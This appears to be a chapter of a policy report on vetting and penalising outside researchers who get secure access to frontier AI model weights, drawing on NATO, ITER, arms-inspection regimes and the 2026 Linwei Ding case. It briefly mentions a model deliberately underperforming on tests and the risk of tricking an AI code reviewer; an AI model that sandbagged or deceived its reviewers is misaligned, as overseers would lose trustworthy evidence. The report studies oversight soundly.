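| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Had held federal grants and now avoided applying (share of past grant holders) | 45% |
| Afraid to conduct research | 42% |
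| Felt unwelcome in the United States | 35% |

These are large numbers, and they come from established professors, who have more protection than a postdoctoral researcher on a visa. But frightened people may have been more willing to answer, there was no comparison group of other scientists, and thinking about leaving is not the same as leaving. The papers did show a steady rise in moves back to China, though better jobs and funding there, or the pandemic, could also explain it.

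In 2025, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at such institutions. The two studies suggest that suspicion makes Chinese-born scientists anxious and changes what they apply for, but that relatively few of the best in AI have left so far. However, the China Initiative did not close laboratories to anyone. A bar on access to frontier models would remove the main reason these researchers came, and the Carnegie figures don't show how they would respond.

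Avoiding federal grants is the more worrying precedent for a secure site. If 45% of past grant holders were prepared to give up money to avoid filling in a form that might be held against them, many would presumably also decline to apply to a site that asks about their relatives. The site's refusal figures would leave these people out and so understate how many researchers its vetting excludes.

### Three hard cases

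The two approaches differ most for people whose personal ties are to a country other than the one that issued their passport. The table shows how existing rules would treat three visitors who want to see controlled technology in the United States, or to do listed research in Britain or France.

| Visitor | US civilian rules | US defence rules (ITAR) | UK scheme | French zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
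| Born in China, now a citizen of Canada only | An export to Canada | An export to China as well, so a policy of denial | Exempt | Checked |
| Iranian citizen with asylum in the United States | Not a foreign person | Not a foreign person | Needs a certificate | Checked |
| French citizen with a brother in Shanghai | An export to France | Licence needed, no policy of denial | Exempt | Checked |

Two American agencies reach opposite results for a Chinese-born Canadian, because the Commerce Department considers her latest citizenship and the State Department considers every citizenship she has ever held. The State Department's approach is more consistent with the argument about compulsion, since her parents may still live in China after she becomes Canadian. But it counts her birthplace against her for life, whatever she does. An individual assessment could favor her if her parents emigrated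 with her and she has not been back in twenty years. It could also count against her if her parents still live in Beijing, even where her Canadian passport alone would have let her in. Neither agency's rules would bar someone with both Chinese and American citizenship, since an American citizen is never a foreign person.

Refugees are the hardest case for a bar based on nationality. An Iranian physicist who fled prison has more reason than most people to resist Tehran, and excluding her because Iran can compel its citizens would penalize her for the coercion she fled. American export law avoids this by treating refugees and people with asylum like citizens, but only if the United States granted their status. An asylum seeker still waiting for a decision is a foreign person, and so is a refugee whom France accepted. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly turning away refugees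 and people with asylum on the mistaken ground that export rules forbade hiring them, but it dropped the case in 2025.

Individual assessment also has a difficulty here. If her parents remain in Iran, officials there could put pressure on her through them, and have a motive to do so because she is an exile. An honest review of her ties might refuse her even though the law would admit her.

The French researcher with a brother in Shanghai passes every nationality test with at most some paperwork, so a rule excluding Chinese citizens would not affect her. Supporters of exclusion could extend the rule to anyone with close family in a rival country, but they would then be judging risk rather than nationality, and would have to investigate everyone to apply it. For a six-week visit, it would take less work to apply the need-to-know rule strictly and tell her whom to call if someone approaches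 her brother. Both measures would work equally well for a Chinese citizen, provided that the law allowed that person on site.

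## Clearing the staff of an international research body

An international research body hires from many countries so that governments which distrust one another can all believe its findings. This makes its staff unusually hard to vet. A background investigation depends on police, court, bank and intelligence records, most of which are in the countries where the person has lived. A government can search its own files and ask friendly governments to search theirs, but it can't search a rival's files and has little reason to believe a rival's report. The body can't investigate these people itself because it has no police force or intelligence service.

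Background checks are hardest for citizens of rival states. The Chinese government has the best records on a researcher who has spent her life in Shanghai, but American officials would suspect that same government of using her. Chinese officials would have the same trouble with an American. Spending more on the investigation would not help much, because the suspected government holds the records investigators need.

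No international body is known to study frontier weights at a secure site today, but other international organisations have had to decide whom to trust since the 1940s. They have relied on four arrangements. The researcher's home government can clear her, the host country can screen her, the organisation can run its own checks, or the state that gives access can reject her individually.

### Clearance by the home government

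NATO's members agreed in a 1997 treaty on information security that each would clear its own citizens. When a German applies for a NATO post that involves information classified Confidential or above, NATO asks the German authorities, who investigate the applicant under German law and send back a certificate. The other 31 members accept the certificate without repeating the investigation, an arrangement called mutual recognition. NATO's security office inspects how members protect shared secrets but does not reinvestigate individuals.

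The European Union adds a step, in which the EU institution that employs the official decides whether to authorise access after her home country has investigated her and given an assurance. If she has lived abroad, investigators are supposed to ask the authorities there for help. The European Space Agency (ESA) has a similar agreement for its classified programmes. ESA's 23 members include Switzerland, which belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, so countries can recognise each other's clearances without a military alliance. They probably need friendly relations, since no ESA member treats another as an adversary.

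These organisations use one common treaty because the number of two-way agreements needed grows quickly with membership. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so twenty states would need 190 agreements. A twenty-first would have to negotiate twenty more, but under a common treaty it signs once. The treaty also sets a minimum standard for every member's investigations. However, each of the twenty members still has to trust the other nineteen, which takes 380 separate judgements, and a treaty can't make a government trust a certificate from a country it fears.

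Mutual recognition of clearances has worked routinely for decades, but its known failures show how one member's mistake can affect the others. Herman Simm ran security at the Estonian defence ministry, where his job included handling clearances for NATO information, and the rest of the alliance relied on those clearances. He was also passing documents to Russian intelligence, and a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison in 2009.

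In the 1970s, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were jointly developing centrifuges to enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, had only a limited clearance but was able to work with secret German designs that needed translating. He left for Pakistan in 1975 and later led its enrichment programme. West Germany lost its designs because the Dutch firm had not enforced the need-to-know rule.

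A home government may also try to make informants of the people it clears. In October 2025, several European news outlets reported that Hungarian intelligence officers posing as diplomats had tried during the 2010s to recruit Hungarians who worked in EU institutions. If the reports are right, the state responsible for vouching for these officials was also trying to recruit them.

Home governments can also use the process for political ends. In 1953 the United States began loyalty investigations of Americans on the United Nations staff, while the Secretary-General was dismissing Americans who had refused to tell Congress whether they were communists. The UN's own tribunal awarded compensation to eleven of them, and the International Court of Justice upheld the awards in 1954.

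These cases are a poor guide to how often home clearance fails, because nobody publishes the number of cleared people who stayed honest. But they suggest that mutual recognition suits countries whose main enemies are outside the group, rather than rivals. If China certified a researcher to the United States, American officials would not be reassured, because the certificate would show only that Beijing trusted her.

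### Screening by the host country

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a clear example of rivals working together on one guarded site. Its seven members are the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea (*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Its founding agreement gives the organisation considerable independence but requires it to follow French law in certain fields, including nuclear safety and protection against malicious acts.

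Under French law, operators of sites that the state has designated as vital, including much of the nuclear industry, can ask officials for an opinion on anyone who needs access. Officials can consult criminal records and police databases, and the person has a right to know when they do. There appears to be no public information on which of these checks ITER's own staff go through or how many people France has turned away. ITER's record is therefore hard to judge, though Russian and Chinese staff have kept working there even since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

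ITER also has much less to keep secret than a frontier AI developer. Its members each build parts of the machine and share most of the know-how, and their governments could ask for most of what a thief might take. Screening therefore serves mainly to keep out saboteurs.

If the host country screens all staff, one authority checks everyone to one standard. It can also use its own intelligence and watch for arrests during a visit. But its files contain very little about someone who arrived recently. The host could also use screening to keep out a researcher whose findings it would dislike. For that reason, agreements between international organisations and their host countries usually oblige the host to let staff in.

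### Checks by the organisation itself

Under the United Nations Charter, staff may not take instructions from any government, and recruitment should put competence and integrity first while drawing on as many countries as possible. UN recruiters confirm degrees, past jobs and references, and search a shared database of people whom UN bodies have found responsible for sexual misconduct. These checks are roughly what a careful private employer would do, and they are the same for applicants of every nationality.

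These checks are weak against a government that chooses the candidate. In 1985 a US Senate committee published an American intelligence estimate that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers. The estimate came from an adversary and may be too high. But Moscow decided which of its citizens went to work there, so the UN's own judgement of them had little effect.

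Much stronger screening would also fail at an infiltration rate that high. If a quarter of a group were spies, about one in 14 of those who passed the National Research Council's strict polygraph would be a spy.

A host country can catch people whom an employer's own checks miss, as a more recent case shows. In 2022 a man with a Brazilian passport and a master's degree from Johns Hopkins University won an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Dutch intelligence identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian military intelligence officer, and officials turned him back on arrival. The court's recruiters had probably seen real qualifications and references, and they could not have known what the Dutch service knew. Without that intelligence, he would have started work.

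CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, leaves much of the judgement to universities. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) reports that about 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries do most of the work on its projects. They come through their own institutes, which have to accept that the work is for peaceful purposes, and CERN expects each researcher to follow its code of conduct. Some partner institutes have fences across their campuses to separate military research groups from civilian ones, and only the civilian groups may work with CERN.

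CERN can be open because it publishes its results. When it ended cooperation with Russian institutes in November 2024, it let Russian citizens employed elsewhere stay. Screening researchers by employer is fairer than screening them by nationality, and an accreditation panel could do the same. This test would not reveal whether an approved institute had sent someone who was working for a government.

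### Refusal by the state that gives access

Arms inspectors enter sensitive sites, so treaties let each inspected state object to individual inspectors through a procedure called designation. For nuclear inspections, the model safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as reprinted in IAEA (2026), requires the agency's director general to send the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state then accepts or declines. An Additional Protocol, which many states have signed, changes the default. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sets out its own version in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

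| | IAEA model safeguards agreement | IAEA Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to object | 30 days | Three months | 30 days |
| If the state stays silent | No designation, because the state must accept | The inspector counts as designated | The inspector counts as designated |
| Objecting later | At any time | At any time | At any time, with effect after 30 days, but not once the state has notice of an inspection |
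| If refusals obstruct the work | The director general can take the matter to the IAEA's board | Same as under the safeguards agreement | The director-general refers the matter to the Executive Council |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can refuse an inspector without giving a reason. This lets it keep its intelligence secret, but it also means that nobody else can tell whether it fears espionage or wants to avoid a good inspector. The state must still accept enough inspectors for the inspecting organisation to rotate them, and it can't remove anyone from a team once it knows that an inspection is coming. If a facility belongs to one country but is located in another, both countries must have accepted the inspector. The same rule could apply to an American model in a data centre abroad.

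Staffing rules are stricter for the short-notice inspections that any member can demand. The director-general designates inspectors for these from among those who already carry out routine inspections, and only the designated inspectors may take part.

States have refused inspectors for reasons that had little to do with their individual records. In late 1997 Iraq demanded that Americans leave the UN teams searching for its banned weapons, and in November it expelled them. The UN withdrew most of its other inspectors rather than let Iraq exclude people by nationality, and the Americans returned about a week later, after Russia mediated. Iran barred 38 IAEA inspectors in January 2007, a few weeks after the Security Council imposed sanctions on it. In September 2023 Iran withdrew the designation of several more, who the IAEA said were about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned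 to the country.

A state can also obstruct an inspector without using the designation procedure. Although the treaty obliges members to issue visas, from 2021 Syria refused one to the lead technical expert of the OPCW team questioning its declaration of chemical weapons, and the talks stalled for long periods. A research body with staff from twenty countries would need a similar promise from its host, and would have to expect the host to break it occasionally.

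The right to refuse candidates becomes much more damaging if every member state has it. If each of twenty states independently rejected 3% of candidates, all twenty would accept only about 54% (0.97²⁰), and the body would need about 110 good candidates to fill 60 posts. If only the state giving access could refuse, the body would need about 62.

In practice, states' refusals would not be independent. With each of twenty states refusing 3% of candidates, the body would lose only 3% if they all refused the same people, and 60% if no two refused the same person. Retaliation would increase the loss, since a government whose citizens were refused could refuse the other state's citizens in return. The body's founders should give the right of refusal to as few states as possible, and only over access to their own models.

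### Sixty researchers and an American model

Suppose an international body with 60 researchers, three from each of twenty member states including the United States and China, wants white-box access to an American company's unreleased model. Assume that American officials would accept clearances from twelve of the other eighteen members but not from the remaining six. The table shows what each arrangement would do on its own.

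| Arrangement | Likely result for the 60 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Home governments clear their own citizens | 39 have a clearance that the United States accepts | Excludes 18 people from the six other states, and the three from China |
| The United States screens everyone as host | All 60 go through a search of American files | For 21 people, those files may be almost empty |
| The body runs its own checks | All 60 go through the same checks | Nobody looks for ties to an intelligence service |
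| The United States may refuse names | About 55 enter, if it refuses the three Chinese researchers and 3% of the other foreigners | Depends on what American officials already know |
| Every member may refuse names | About 33 enter, if each independently refuses 3% | Gives nineteen other states a say over a model that isn't theirs |

Home clearance admits the fewest people of the four arrangements that leave the decision to one government or to the body, but it is the only one in which someone with good local records investigates the 36 researchers from trusted allies. A sensible system would use home clearance for those researchers and combine it with parts of the other arrangements. The body would confirm everyone's identity, skill and employment. Trusted allies would certify their own citizens, and American officials would check all 60 names against their files. If each check cost what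 the FBI spends on its pathogen check, the total would be about $16,000. The United States would then have 30 days to refuse anyone without giving reasons, and the body would publish the number of refusals.

Such a system might admit 50 or more of the 60, though that would depend heavily on how American officials treated the six states outside the trusted group. If one researcher in a thousand were hostile, a body of 60 would still have about a 6% chance of including at least one, and the chance would rise to 45% if one in a hundred were. The site would therefore need strong containment under any clearance system.

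The three Chinese researchers would probably not get on-site access, and the effect depends on what the body is for. If its job is to find flaws in models and tell the developers, it loses three good researchers. It loses much of its purpose if it is meant to assure China that an American company is keeping an agreement, because the Chinese government would have to rely on a report from people the US government had selected.

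Excluding staff by nationality would seem inconsistent with the AI companies' own hiring. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that a double-digit percentage of researchers at these companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a clearance. A developer could fairly answer that it knows its employees well, pays them and can dismiss them, but has no such control over a visitor employed by an international organisation, who may also be immune from American courts for official acts. Still, a developer that already lets Chinese citizens work near the weights can't easily argue that nationality alone makes a visitor too dangerous.

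The developer must also consent. Under the inspection treaties, the state promises access and then makes private companies grant it. No treaty or American law requires a developer to admit an international body's staff, so the company could still refuse a researcher whom the US government had accepted.

### What proposals for international AI bodies say about staff

Most of the many proposals for international AI institutions are much clearer about what the institution would do than about who would vet its staff. Those that address vetting tend to pick one of the existing arrangements.

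One option is to let the host country clear the staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one such arrangement, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would develop frontier AI together. The computers would be in the United States, and the American national security community would run physical, cyber and personnel security. The paper acknowledges that intrusive clearances and limits on travel would be drawbacks. The arrangement settles who decides on clearances, but only if the allies agree to let American officials judge their citizens.

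Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes that nine states found a project to build AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence closely. The other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, matter most to the supply of advanced chips. Nine states form 36 pairs, compared with 190 for twenty states. If each of the nine independently rejected 3% of candidates, about 24% of candidates would be rejected by at least one state. Forethought acknowledges that more participants could make information security harder, and that its plan is less likely to include China than a UN-led project would be.

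The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would ban the largest training runs and put American and Chinese inspectors in the facilities that carry out medium-sized ones. Both would have to approve each medium-sized run in writing before it starts. The inspectors could see the training code and data under supervision, with every access logged, but could not take data or storage devices away. Selected organisations with a high risk of doing forbidden research would also have resident auditors from both countries.

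For inspections of suspected sites, the draft borrows from designation. The inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the team, which is chosen from lists kept by a central technical body. The articles on inspection specify who may approve inspectors but not who investigates their backgrounds. This omission makes some sense because the technical body would have to pass everything it received to both governments, so a Chinese inspector who reported to Beijing would often be sharing information that China was due to receive anyway.

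*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that inspectors check that a run uses only approved, known techniques. This avoids the vetting problem by limiting what there is to protect. The arrangement would be hard to transfer to safety research, because safety researchers study the newest models with the newest methods, which developers most want to hide from competitors and from China.

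*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later MIRI paper, lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying such a treaty. They include interviews with researchers, which the researcher's home country might oversee to prevent misconduct, and secured workplaces without personal devices. The verification authority might consist of representatives from some signatory countries, but Scher leaves its design open, calling it mainly a political question.

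His most useful suggestion for staffing is to let AI systems review a company's code and report only what bears on compliance. A human inspector could learn that a program used a forbidden method without having to see the program. If that worked, inspectors could come from almost anywhere, since they would learn much less that they could take home. He also lists obstacles, including the difficulty of proving to outsiders that the right review happened every time and of stopping anyone from tricking the reviewing system.

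### Would the United States let foreigners in?

An international body would also need the American government's tolerance, which has shifted several times in 2026. In June the Commerce Department briefly required a licence before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's models. In August the administration finished the voluntary testing framework that the president had ordered in June. The administration had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the June controls made the framework voluntary in name only, because companies had seen what could happen to a developer that displeased officials.

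The known details of the framework come from people who attended briefings. According to Axios, the model stays in high-security storage during the government's review, the company limits its own employees' access, and detailed logs record who uses it. "Trusted partners" may get early access, but the sources could not tell whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. A senior official explained the policy to Politico by saying that the developers are "American companies". The stated aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models.

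On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, so developers could again give the British institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed whether the framework prevents sharing with foreign governments as a question left open by its secrecy. It seems that American policy currently permits sharing with Britain, and that no published rule specifies whether it would permit sharing with anyone else.

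The British institute lost access for some weeks although no individual was under suspicion. It is a government body with its own vetted staff, in the country with perhaps the closest intelligence ties to the United States. An international body could clear all 60 of its researchers and still lose access because of a decision about countries. Its founders would need a written agreement with the American government, probably with a notice period, before they spent much on clearances.

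### Partial answers

Several less ambitious arrangements could let an international body start work before anyone solved the clearance problem.

The most practical option is to give people different levels of access. All 60 researchers could send prompts to the model and read its answers, a smaller group could see activations, and very few would work on machines that hold the weights. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes a May 2026 event where experts discussed similar measures, including role-based permissions and a division of duties so that nobody controls a whole process. They also wanted wider participation beyond Western institutions, which tiered access would make easier.

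Under the inspection treaties, nuclear and chemical inspectors may not operate a plant themselves and must ask its staff to carry out any step they need. A researcher could likewise design an experiment on the model's internals and have a cleared colleague run it and return the result. She would see less and work more slowly. The main objection is that a test for deliberate underperformance may depend on noticing something unexpected in the activations, and a researcher who receives only the result she asked for would probably miss it.

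Tiers are also unfair if they follow nationality too closely. If all three Chinese researchers are in the outer tier and all three Americans in the inner one, the body has repeated the exclusion internally. Assigning tiers by project, with inner-tier access only for people whose experiments need it, would cause less resentment, though the United States could still bar particular people from that tier.

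Mixed teams guard against tampering and false reports, because two researchers from rival countries are unlikely to take orders from the same intelligence service or to cover for each other. Their joint signature would also make a finding more credible, because each government would have had a researcher present. Mixed teams do much less to prevent a researcher from leaking secrets from memory.

An international body could avoid showing staff a rival country's model by splitting the work by nationality. Chinese staff would test Chinese models, Americans would test American ones, and the body would write the tests and compare the results. ITER divides its work in a similar way, with each member building its own components. But a country's dishonest testing of its own model would be much harder to detect than a badly made magnet, which the other ITER members would discover when it did not fit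 the reactor.

The body could instead keep Americans and Chinese away from each other's models and send researchers from the other eighteen states, which leaves 54 people. But someone has to decide who counts as neutral. After the Korean War, each side nominated two countries to a commission to monitor the armistice. The UN command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the communist side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The members split along the same lines as the sides that had nominated them, and the inspection teams stopped work in 1956. An AI body might do better to require that the United States and China both accept each person. If each independently refused 3% of candidates, about 6% would be excluded, though the real figures might be far higher.

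Staff on loan from allied governments would be the easiest to clear, since they could arrive with clearances that the United States already accepts. But relying on them could expose the body to accusations of spying, as happened to the UN in Iraq. Governments lent the UN many of the experts who searched for Iraqi weapons in the 1990s, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made the charge much harder to dismiss. That December, the Security Council replaced the inspection commission with one whose staff worked for the UN.

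Staff on loan from allied governments would suit a body that tests models for those governments, which need to trust only one another, but not a body that has to convince Beijing. An expert whose salary and next promotion come from Washington or London will look like an agent of that government even if she is independent.

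## Penalties for breaches

Vetting and supervision will sometimes fail, so a secure site has to decide in advance how to penalise people who break its rules. There appears to be no public scale of penalties for outside researchers who study frontier weights, but data services, courts and security agencies already use most of the penalties such a scale would need. International organisations also have rules for cases where national courts cannot try the offender.

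### Seven penalties, lightest first

1. Retraining. Under the draft accreditation rules that ONS put out for consultation in 2026, officials could require a researcher to take extra training at any time, and suspend her if she did not complete or pass it.
2. Suspension. ONS warns users of its Secure Research Service that connecting in an unapproved way may cost them their access. Alan Turing Institute's *Data incidents*, a procedure from Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lets staff suspend a user temporarily or permanently, and also shut down the whole environment.
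3. Exclusion. The ONS draft lists ten grounds for withdrawing a researcher's accreditation. She could apply again later.
4. Suspension of the researcher's institution. The rules of ADRN (2015), a former British network for research on government records, required a legal representative of the researcher's employer to sign her agreement, so that both accepted the penalties. Our Future Health's *Withdrawal of accreditation*, from a British health research programme, provides for withdrawing approval from an entire computing environment, after a chance to fix the fault and a review by an independent third party.
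5. Damages under contract. In 2020 a court confirmed an arbitration award of about $179 million against Anthony Levandowski, who had broken his employment contract when he left Google's self-driving car project. He filed for bankruptcy.
6. Loss of clearance. A contractor's employee whose clearance the Pentagon revokes can't reapply for a year, and often loses her job as well.
7. Prosecution. Someone who discloses confidential American census records can go to prison for up to five years.

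The lighter penalties serve more to protect data than to punish. The ONS policy on research access allows penalties where an investigation concludes that they would help to protect the data. A researcher who made an honest mistake, reported it and understood it might then need only retraining. The UK Data Service, which supplies researchers with social and economic data, has a policy with tables that match examples of rule-breaking to penalties. An AI developer could draw up similar tables at almost no cost. Visitors would know the penalty for a breach beforehand, and the developer would find it harder to punish a critic more severely than a friend for the same act.

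ONS's draft would also let officials withdraw a project's approval after a data breach, which would stop the work of colleagues who had done nothing wrong. Officials could give other secure environments the names of people they had suspended or removed. Under its privacy notice, ONS may already share a researcher's details with those environments when it only suspects a breach. This can prevent someone from moving to another site before an investigation ends. But there are only a few frontier developers, so if they shared names in this way, one unproven suspicion could shut a researcher out of the whole field.

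Punishing a university for a researcher's breach gives it a reason to carefully choose and supervise the researchers it sends, but also a reason to keep quiet about breaches or refuse to sign an access agreement. A sensible rule would suspend the university only if it had ignored a warning or hidden what it knew.

It is hard to tell how often these penalties are imposed. The British panel publishes how many researchers it accredits, but there appears to be no public count of those who have lost accreditation. There also appears to be no known prosecution of an accredited researcher under the British or American data laws. This could mean that researchers follow the rules, that staff handle breaches quietly, or that breaches go unnoticed.

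### The offences

A researcher who took data or secrets from a secure site could face several charges, and the maximum sentence depends heavily on what she took and for whom.

| Law | What it punishes | State of mind | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Digital Economy Act 2017, most research data | Disclosing information that identifies someone | Knowing that it is forbidden, or reckless about it | 2 years and a fine |
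| The same Act, tax authorities' data | Disclosing personal information | None, but reasonable belief that it was lawful is a defence | 2 years and a fine |
| US census law (Title 13) | Disclosing protected census information | None stated | 5 years and $250,000 |
| US theft of trade secrets | Taking a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit | Intending or knowing that it will injure the owner | 10 years and $250,000 per count |
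| US economic espionage | Taking a trade secret | Intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent tied to one | 15 years and $5 million per count |
| UK National Security Act 2023, trade secrets | Obtaining or disclosing a trade secret without authority | Knew, or ought to have known, that it was unauthorised; also needs a link to a foreign power | 14 years and a fine |
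| UK National Security Act 2023, protected information | Obtaining or disclosing restricted information for a purpose that harms the UK's safety or interests | Knew, or ought to have known, of the harmful purpose; also needs a link to a foreign power | Life |

The British research-data offence, under the Digital Economy Act, covers only data from which someone could work out a person's identity, including by combining the data with published information. A researcher who passed on records that could not identify anyone could therefore lose accreditation without committing this crime. The main offence also exempts whistleblowing that employment law protects, and publication for journalism in the public interest. Neither exemption applies to people who disclose tax records.

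US census law binds researchers with Special Sworn Status just as it binds the Census Bureau's own staff. It sets a maximum fine of $5,000 for breaches, but general federal sentencing law raises the limit to $250,000.

An AI company would rely mainly on trade-secret law to protect its model weights, because the laws that protect census returns and tax records do not cover them. In the United States, a trade secret must have economic value because others do not have it, and its owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. Weights on guarded servers almost certainly qualify. The need for reasonable measures gives a developer a legal reason to be strict with every visitor, since a thief's lawyers will cite any lax treatment as evidence that its measures were inadequate.

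The UK's National Security Act punishes theft of trade secrets only if the thief acts for, or intends to benefit, a foreign power (a foreign government, its agencies or its ruling party). English law has no general crime of stealing a trade secret. A visitor who took a training method from a London site to sell to a private rival might therefore face only a civil suit, though copying files without permission would probably be a computer offence.

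### The case of Linwei Ding

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the best test of the American laws. He was an insider who stole documents about AI infrastructure, not model weights.

Ding joined Google in May 2019. In the spring of 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government counted 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, that he had moved within a year. At trial, prosecutors relied on 105 of them, which described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models.

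During this period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and then founded his own company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while he was in China, so that he would appear to be at work. An escort would detect this deception, which badge records alone would not reveal.

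The Google engineer's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, some of which carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. In January 2026 the jury still convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each offence for each of the seven categories of secret.

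On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge had ruled before the trial that prosecutors did not have to show that a foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. They still had to prove that Ding, when he stole the documents, meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would. The uploads ended in April 2023, and the evidence about working with state bodies came from that autumn. By then, the judge found, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports. The December download came after that, but the judge said that prosecutors had never told the jury it was a separate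 theft.

Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. The remaining counts carried up to 70 years in total. Ding's lawyers had sought three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. The judge had already called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

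ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittals. Ding is appealing against his convictions. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and four entities connected with its investor, under a 2023 law on the theft of American trade secrets. Americans may not buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Such sanctions can hurt those who profit from a theft even if no American court can try them.

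Sentences in other cases vary widely. Levandowski received 18 months for stealing Google's self-driving car secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Prosecutors had asked for 27 months, partly to deter others. President Trump pardoned him before he served any of his sentence. Chenguang Gong received 46 months for stealing missile-detection secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms when the loss is larger, so someone who stole a complete model would probably be punished more severely than Ding was. Still, the statutory maximum does not reliably indicate how long someone will serve.

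### Mistakes, recklessness and intent

Researchers whose breaches cause a host similar losses can deserve very different treatment. Suppose three visitors each let the same training document out of a secure site. One carries it out by accident among her approved notes and finds it when she gets home. Another knows what the output check is for but skips it because she is late for a flight. The third sells the document to a rival developer.

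Retraining is enough for an honest mistake that the researcher reports at once, but the site should also ask why its reviewers missed the document. The test failures that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 seem to fall into this category, since the fault lay in configurations and controls. Recklessness, or taking a risk that one knows to be unreasonable, justifies temporary exclusion. British law would allow prosecution for a reckless disclosure of identifiable data, but American trade-secret law would not apply to the visitor with the flight to catch, because she did not mean to benefit anyone at the owner's expense. Deliberate theft justifies prosecution, and a heavier sentence if the thief was working for a state.

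Ordinary carelessness falls between a mistake and recklessness. The ONS draft covers one form of it by allowing officials to withdraw accreditation from someone who has "negligently enabled" an unaccredited person to see identifiable data.

Suspension and exclusion should depend on the risk a researcher took, and damages on the harm that followed. If two researchers each leave a password on a desk and a thief finds only one of the passwords, both took the same risk, so it seems unfair to exclude one researcher and retrain the other. A developer whose weights had been stolen would be unlikely to accept a short suspension for the person responsible, which is a good reason to fix the penalties beforehand.

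The rules should also reward people for admitting mistakes. Under a well-tested scheme in American aviation, a pilot who inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, provided that there was no crime or accident and no violation in the previous five years. A secure site would need a much shorter deadline, perhaps a few hours, because a stolen password can be misused until someone cancels it.

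### Three people who might break the rules

A rational thief would weigh the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If one thief in ten were caught and convicted, a sentence like Ding's would average about 36 days in prison per thief. If half were, the average would be 182 days, with no change in the law. Criminologists have generally found that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, though they have mostly studied ordinary crime. Detection of model theft is uncertain. Ding made his first uploads about nineteen months before he left Google, and nobody has publicly identified who leaked LLaMA in 2023.

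The threat of ten years in prison will hardly affect a careless academic, because she isn't thinking about the penalty when she forgets the rules. A small, certain penalty might influence her, particularly if her university would also suffer, and a reminder at the door might work better still. Heavy penalties could make matters worse by leading her to hide a mistake that staff could have contained.

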